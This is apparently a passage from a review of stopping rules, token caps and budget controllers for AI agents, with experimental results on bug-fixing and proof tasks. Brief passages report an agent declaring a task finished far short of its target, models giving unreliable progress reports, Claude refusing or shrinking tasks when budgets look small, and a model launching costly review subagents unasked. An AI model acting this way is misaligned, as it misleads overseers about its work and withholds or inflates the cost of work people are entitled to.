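TokenCast depends on relevant records. On a type of task absent from its training data, its forecasts during a run had errors 47 percent larger than the agent's own. With records of 20 such tasks, its errors were 15 percent smaller.

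### Stopping runs that will exceed the cap

Ouyang and colleagues then replayed 288 runs of GPT-5.4 on 144 bug reports, with seven different caps. The fixed cap stopped a run when it reached the limit. The controller stopped it as soon as the tokens used plus the forecast number still needed exceeded the same limit. The table shows three of the caps.

| Cap | Runs completed under either rule | Tokens per run, fixed cap | Tokens per run, controller | Saving |
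|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 59.7% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

The saving averaged 21.3 percent over the seven caps, all of it from runs that would have hit the cap anyway. At the lowest cap, these runs accounted for about 121,000 of the 154,700 tokens per run, and the controller saved 44 percent of that amount. At the highest cap, it saved 36 percent of a much smaller amount. Such a controller is therefore most useful when the cap stops many runs. With forecasts this uncertain, the controller would normally stop a few runs that would have finished within the cap, so the exact match in completed runs may not hold on new tasks.

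The same replay tested the agent's own forecasts, which were informative but used more tokens than they saved. With a cap of 604,000 tokens, a controller using the forecasts completed 79.9 percent of runs, the same share as with a fixed cap of 440,000. Excluding the forecasts, it used 224,600 tokens per run, 13 percent fewer than under that fixed cap and about as many as TokenCast needed to complete the same share. But making the forecasts took another 268,300 tokens per run. Forecasting less often might keep some of the benefit, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test that.

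### Why completing a run isn't solving the task

In this replay, a run counts as complete if it reaches the end that Ouyang and colleagues recorded, whether the agent submitted a correct patch, submitted a wrong one, or hit an execution limit. The replay doesn't measure whether the agent fixed the bug.

A run can also be incomplete even though the agent has already made the fix. In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 changed the source code of a data-analysis library, and its checks passed after 15 of 21 calls. It then used another 92,000 tokens, 38 percent of the run's total, to inspect the changes and prepare its submission. A cap that ended the run during this stage would have left it incomplete, although a harness like SWE-agent would still submit the existing edits.

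Two rules that complete the same runs may therefore solve different numbers of tasks. Suppose the fixed cap and the controller both stop the same 40 of 100 runs. The cap lets those runs continue for longer, so ten of them might end with a working patch, compared with four under the controller. The controller would save tokens but fix six fewer bugs.

How to score a stopped run depends on the task. *GainCtrl* (2026) also tests a controller on recorded runs, but scores the quality of the result. In its shopping task, a purchase counts only if the agent submits it before the step cap, but in its simulated science tasks, a stopped agent keeps partial credit for the state it has reached.

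### Stopping when the agent's tests pass

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified and used the hidden tests to score the patches that existed partway through. This let them calculate which patch a stopping rule would have submitted and how much it would have saved. Applying different rules to the same runs also removes much of the random variation between runs. Detecting a 2-point change in the success rate takes 56 tasks this way, compared with about 1,200 using separate runs, which is more than the benchmark contains.

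The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, often kept working after its own tests had passed. In the mini-SWE-agent harness, it ran an average of 18 more commands after the first pass. These extra commands accounted for 42 percent of the cost of such runs, and in 80 to 87 percent of the runs the agent submitted the patch it already had.

The researchers tested an external rule that ends the run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. They compared it with a cap on turns, set so that three quarters of unrestricted runs would stay under it. The cap cut costs by 13 to 21 percent. It lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points if the harness discarded unfinished work, and by up to 4.3 points if the harness submitted the current patch. The two-pass rule cut costs by 18 to 23 percent and lowered the success rate by less than 3 points.

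These figures come from an early round of scoring that missed some edits. After a partial correction, the two-pass rule cut cost by 22.8 percent on 386 new runs and lowered the fix rate by 1.0 point, although the true loss could be more than 2 points. Yang and colleagues did not rescore the cap. If each run costs $2, the rule saves about $46 per 100 runs and loses about one fix, so it is worthwhile if a fix is worth less than about $46.

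How much a rule loses also depends on the harness. Yang and colleagues express the loss as the product of three quantities: the share of runs the rule stops, the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and the net share of those changes that would have repaired the patch. In SWE-agent, these were 88, 40 and 8 percent, so the rule lost 2.8 points and saved 54.2 percent. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent would have changed its patch in only 10 percent of the stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points.

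With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so the rule raised the success rate by 0.9 percentage points while saving 13.5 percent. The rule almost never applied to models that rarely ran the project's tests.

### The agent's own judgement that it is done

Yang and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B decide when to submit. Telling it in advance to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4 percent. In another experiment, they asked it at the first passing test whether it wanted to submit. It said yes in 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases, but usually it ignored the question and ran its next check. In 61 to 72 percent of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests.

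A fresh copy of the model, given only the bug report, the patch and the test result, did somewhat better. Stopping at its first approval saved 14.0 percent and lost 0.5 points. On the same runs, the two-pass rule saved 20.8 percent and also lost 0.5 points.

This caution is compatible with the earlier tests, in which coding agents overestimated the chance that their finished patches would succeed. An overconfident agent can still keep checking if there is no penalty for another check, as in the theoretical example of endless checking.

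Training changed the agent's behaviour where instructions had not. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, each cut off once its tests had passed twice. With no external rule in place, the trained agent saved an average of 30.0 percent on new tasks over six training runs. It lost an average of 1.2 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 3.1 to a gain of 1.2. Fine-tuning without examples of stopping saved nothing, and training the agent to stop at random points made it give up on almost every task. The agent had learned to follow a good stopping rule, which doesn't require it to make accurate forecasts.

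### The choice of cap for comparison

A controller can look good simply because it is compared with a cap that is too high. In *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026) replayed records of 48 short programming problems. The system first tried a low-compute method and switched to longer reasoning if a public test failed. After 512 generation steps, a rule stopped the reasoning if it had begun with the words "Thinking Process:" and otherwise let it continue to 1,536 steps.

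The rule got 35 of 48 problems right using 25,280 tokens. A fixed budget of 3,072 steps also got 35 right but used 45,257 tokens, so the rule used 44 percent fewer. A fixed budget of 1,024 steps got 33 right using 26,304 tokens. The rule used only 4 percent fewer tokens than that, and the two additional problems it got right could easily be luck.

This evidence is weak for other reasons too. The opening words are a pattern in one model's output and don't measure whether more reasoning would help. In an earlier test on five other types of task, the rule used 5 percent more tokens than the 1,024-step budget and achieved the same result. Wei and colleagues also had not fully reconciled the total of 35 with their records of individual problems. As with fixed cuts on reasoning models, the relevant comparison is with the best cap a developer could have chosen beforehand.

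### The comparisons side by side

The savings in the table have different baselines. TokenCast saves 21.3 percent on top of a fixed cap, while the two-pass rule saves 22.8 percent relative to letting every run finish.

| What decided the stop | Compared with | Held equal | Saved | Lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent that saw a budget of 10 (Liu and colleagues) | Hidden cap of 100 | Accuracy, roughly | 31% of the price | Nothing measurable |
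| BATS, until a budget ran out (Liu and colleagues) | Repeated runs of the ordinary agent | Tool calls | Nothing | More correct answers at every budget |
| Agent trained with Gate (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*) | Agent trained with a hard cutoff | Stated budget | Not measured | 4.2 points gained |
| TokenCast's forecasts (Ouyang and colleagues) | Fixed cap | Runs completed | 21.3% of tokens | Bug fixes not measured |
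| The agent's own forecasts (Ouyang and colleagues) | Fixed cap | Runs completed (79.9%) | Nothing: 91% more tokens | Bug fixes not measured |
| Turn cap, current patch submitted (Yang and colleagues) | Letting runs finish | The recorded runs | 13–21% of cost | Up to 4.3 points lost |
| Two passing tests, mini-SWE-agent (Yang and colleagues) | Letting runs finish | The recorded runs | 22.8% of cost | 1.0 point lost |
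| Two passing tests, SWE-agent (Yang and colleagues) | Letting runs finish | The recorded runs | 54.2% of cost | 2.8 points lost |
| Fresh copy of the model as judge (Yang and colleagues) | Letting runs finish | The recorded runs | 14.0% of cost | 0.5 points lost |
| Agent trained to stop after two passes (Yang and colleagues) | Untrained agent | Tasks | 30.0% of cost | 1.2 points lost |
| Opening words of the reasoning (Wei and colleagues) | Fixed budget of 3,072 steps | Number correct | 44% of tokens | None in total |

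None of these experiments compares an agent that knows its budget with an external controller at equal spending. The tests of requested working times instead measured whether agents used the time they were given.

All these rules save much less than perfect stopping with hindsight would. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues calculate that perfect stopping would cut the cost by 75 percent. Just over half of that saving would come from ending successful runs as soon as the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30 percent of runs that never succeed.

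The two-pass rule does little to stop failing runs, because it needs passing tests. Lin and colleagues target failing runs by stopping at the first "impossible" verdict. TokenCast stops runs that will be expensive, which won't necessarily fail. In Yang and colleagues' data, when two runs of the same task had different outcomes, the more expensive run succeeded in 36 to 58 percent of pairs. A controller that always stopped the more expensive run would therefore lose the successful one about half the time.

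## What happens in deployed systems

In most deployed systems, the model decides when it has finished, but a cap ends the run if the model reaches it first. Systems differ in how much of this the user can control and in what the caps limit.

### What users can set

Anthropic has moved the decision about how long to think from the user to the model. Users of some earlier Claude models could set a budget of reasoning tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2, the version current in late November 2026, rejects any request that includes such a budget or tries to turn reasoning off. The model decides whether to think and for how long, and the user picks one of five effort levels, which don't fix the amount of reasoning. In its *Migration guide* for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic notes that the old token budget has no direct replacement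 and that effort is "not a thinking budget". OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting also leaves the exact amount of reasoning to the model.

Prompting a model to think less has become less effective. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. In a coding product at the highest effort levels, Fable 5.2 also started subagents (further agents that handle part of a task) to review its own work. Fable 5.1 did not do this on the same work. Subagents can account for much of a session's bill, and an effort level does not assign a cost to each additional review.

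Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 defaults to high. If a developer switches between them without setting the level, the cost, speed and quality of results change without an error message.

More reasoning effort does not always help. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol six design tasks for data-centre power converters. The model passed 6 of 12 attempts at both a low and a high reasoning setting, but wrote 2.2 times as many tokens at the high one. Twelve attempts per setting are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

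Anthropic's firmest limit applies to a single response, which can contain at most 128,000 tokens, or about $5 worth at Fable 5.2's price. This doesn't limit the cost of a whole run, which can include hundreds of responses. For a run, Anthropic offers the advisory countdown described earlier, with a minimum of 20,000 tokens. It recommends first running typical tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each uses, and setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile. About one task in a hundred would have exceeded that budget, so it is generous, consistent with the theory of limits.

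### How frameworks end a run

Many developers build agents on a framework, a software library that supplies most of the harness. Wang and colleagues examined the documentation and source code of 17 widely used frameworks to find out what ends a normal run.

| What ends a normal run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| The model replies without requesting a tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
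| The model calls a special "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| The model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| The model gives some other or unspecified signal | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The framework applies a condition or counts rounds | LlamaIndex, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Unclear from the documentation | CrewAI |

In 13 of the 17 frameworks, the model normally chooses when to stop. The entry for LangGraph describes its ready-made agent, but developers can also write their own stopping conditions. Several frameworks add a cap in case the model doesn't stop soon enough. Vercel's framework, for example, stops the agent after 20 steps by default. Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks to cover a range of software and did not weight them by use, so the count doesn't show what share of deployed agents stop this way.

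The most common rule ends a run when the model replies without requesting a tool, which can happen by accident. A model might write "Next I will run the tests" but not request them, and the harness then treats the work as finished. A model can also end a run deliberately before the task is done. In one run that Wang and colleagues recorded, an agent had to restore a customer's phone connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent called the finish tool when the measured speed was 27.5, and the harness ended the run. A harness that compared the measurement with the target would have let the agent continue. Since models' progress reports are often unreliable, Wang and colleagues recommend checking them against the actual state of the task wherever software can read it.

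### Caps chosen from trial runs

Mathematical proof allows a complete check. ProofCoder, which Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, describe, is an agent that proves statements about computer programs with Rocq, software that verifies every step of a proof. The harness counts a run as a success only when Rocq accepts the whole proof, and the agent can neither change the statement nor leave gaps. A run can also end because the agent gives up or because it reaches one of three caps:

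- 200,000 tokens, not counting text that the provider has already processed and cached
- 5 million tokens in total, including cached text
- 30 minutes

Afonso and colleagues set these caps based on what they could afford and on preliminary runs, in which higher limits produced few additional proofs. They made uncached tokens the main measure because one version of the agent writes a whole proof at a time and another writes a single step. A cap on the number of calls would have favoured the version that writes whole proofs.

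Leaving out cached text also brings the count closer to the real cost. Over 693 runs, Li and colleagues found that only 6 percent of the tokens the harness counted required new computation. The rest were text the server had already stored. Cached text is therefore cheaper. In the earlier example of an agent that re-reads 3.9 million tokens over forty rounds, this would cost about $31 at Fable 5.2's full input price but only 78 cents at its price for cached text. A cap on total tokens can therefore stop a long run that has cost very little, which is why ProofCoder's cap is so high.

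Nobody knows which of the 280 test statements are provable, so an agent that couldn't give up would use its whole budget on every unprovable one. With GPT-6 Sol, the best version of ProofCoder proved 60 percent of the statements in each of two sets. On the larger set, it cost an average of 8 cents per attempt, while AutoRocq, an earlier system, proved 47 percent at 18 cents per attempt. AutoRocq could also give up, so Afonso and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much giving up saved or how many provable statements the agents abandoned.

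Caps that suit one model may not suit another. The same version of ProofCoder averaged 7 minutes on statements from the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Sol and almost 17 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Afonso and colleagues expected the 30-minute limit to affect only unusual runs, but given Sonnet's average, it may well have cut off quite a few of that model's runs.

### Doubling the budget

A cap set too low can waste more compute than it saves. Li and colleagues tested this on agents that build a simulated power converter from a written specification, starting from an empty file. The main model, Flash-Next, ran on a small device on the researchers' premises. The harness stopped each run after a fixed number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens.

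| | Cap of 115,000 tokens | Cap of 230,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 1 of 48 | 32 of 62 |
| Output tokens per solved task | 5.4 million | 0.4 million |
| Running time per solved task | 70 hours | 5.2 hours |

With the lower cap, 26 of the 48 runs ended with the file still empty, because the agent had used its whole budget before building anything. Doubling the cap made each failure up to twice as expensive but cut the number of failures per success from 47 to about one. Li and colleagues express the expected cost of a solved task as

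cost of a successful run + (1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of a failed run

where *p* is the success rate. When *p* is small, the second term dominates, so a higher cap saves compute if it raises *p* enough.

The right cap again depends on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 12 attempts at three of these tasks with the lower cap, using 12 to 49 percent of it. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the success rate on a few runs at two budgets. They did not try a cap above 230,000 tokens on these tasks, so a higher one might have reduced the cost per solved task further.

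The enforced limit mattered more than the stated one. In four runs with a larger model, the task description gave the budget as 115,000 tokens, but the harness allowed 230,000. All four runs passed, compared with only 1 of 8 earlier runs on the same two tasks when the harness enforced a limit of 115,000. The agent had no count of the tokens it had used, so it could not tell how close it was to the stated limit.

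### Showing what is left

Li and colleagues then added the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result on two of the construction tasks. Without this notice, 10 of 24 runs ended at the cap, including 4 that had already saved a working model. With it, 2 of 16 runs ended at the cap, and neither had a working model. Energy use per solved task fell by about 40 percent.

The share of runs that passed rose from 14 of 24 to 12 of 16, which could easily be chance. Even the fall in runs ending at the cap is uncertain. A simple exact test on those counts, ignoring which task each run attempted, gives about an 8 percent probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The fall is still plausible, because a shrinking budget gives an agent with a working model a reason to submit.

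A countdown can also make an agent stop too soon. Anthropic warns that a budget clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, may lead Claude to refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or hand in a partial result. It advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else.

Developers can cause the same problem by accident. If their software resends the full history with every request and also subtracts the tokens already used from the remaining budget, the countdown falls too fast and the model wraps up with plenty of budget left. The model mentioned earlier, which hurried as it neared its text limit, was also reacting to how much room it seemed to have. Anthropic does not report how often this behaviour occurs. In the power-electronics test, the budget was large enough for most runs to succeed, which may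 be why the notice did no visible harm.

### Why a monthly cap acts too late

The longer an agent works unattended, the more compute it can use before anyone checks on it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, autonomous runs can last for hours, and developers should consider using scheduled jobs to check on them.

Many companies rely on a monthly spending cap for a team or an account. Microsoft argues that such a cap can't stop a runaway run, because the total it acts on is known only after the run has finished. Suppose a team has $3,000 a month and an agent gets stuck in a loop on the second day. A limit of $5 per run would stop the loop at $5, while a monthly cap, even one checked before every request, would let the loop use nearly all the money and would then block the team's other agents too.

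Microsoft makes this argument while presenting its own open-source tool, TokenOps, which keeps one account of spending for each run. At about 80 percent of the budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it has. If the next response could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens it or stops the run. It also responds when an agent keeps repeating the same action and getting the same result, first with a correction and then by stopping the run. TokenOps makes these decisions without using a language model, and it does not assess whether the agent's answer is right or worth the money.

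In an early version, a bug meant that two agents sharing a run with a $2 limit could spend $4 together, because each counted only its own spending. The same thing can happen when a model starts subagents to review its work, if the harness counts each agent's spending separately.

In Microsoft's 27-trial test of TokenOps, average spending fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents per run, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. However, Microsoft compared it with no limit at all, so a plain cap on each run might have saved as much. Runs that finished within the cap may also have given wrong answers, particularly after a switch to a weaker model.

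### What companies report about their spending

Businesses were increasingly worried about their AI bills by mid-2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) linked that model's effort setting to this concern.

Pike (2026), in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, reports that he and his startup co-founder had automated much of their coding and were spending $10,000 a week. He added up the cost only after a stream of emails about extra charges, and he notes that the money would pay for a good engineer.

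The harness was part of the cause. The company ran many of its agents in a cloud service whose instructions pushed them to keep going until they needed input from the user, and to upload unfinished work early. These agents uploaded intermediate work about ten times as often as agents in sessions that people directed, and each upload set off automated tests and reviews by other models. A cap on the coding agent's own tokens would not have covered the cost of these tests and reviews. When the agents stopped depended on the service's instructions as well as the models' judgement.

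Pike writes that the company cut its spending sharply within days and kept most of its speed. He recommends using cheaper models for easy tasks, shortening tool output, checking for errors earlier and leaving agents idle when they have nothing useful to do. None of these is a cap. His account can't show which change saved the most or whether a cap would have worked as well, because no similar team carried on as before.

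Such accounts are also selective, because people have more reason to write about a surprising bill than about limits that worked. False aborts are also harder to notice, since a run that a cap stopped one step from success looks the same on the bill as a hopeless one. Public reports therefore probably overstate how common runaway spending is relative to false aborts. A company could measure both by randomly assigning different caps to similar tasks, letting a sample of the runs that reach their cap continue to the end, and counting how many succeed.
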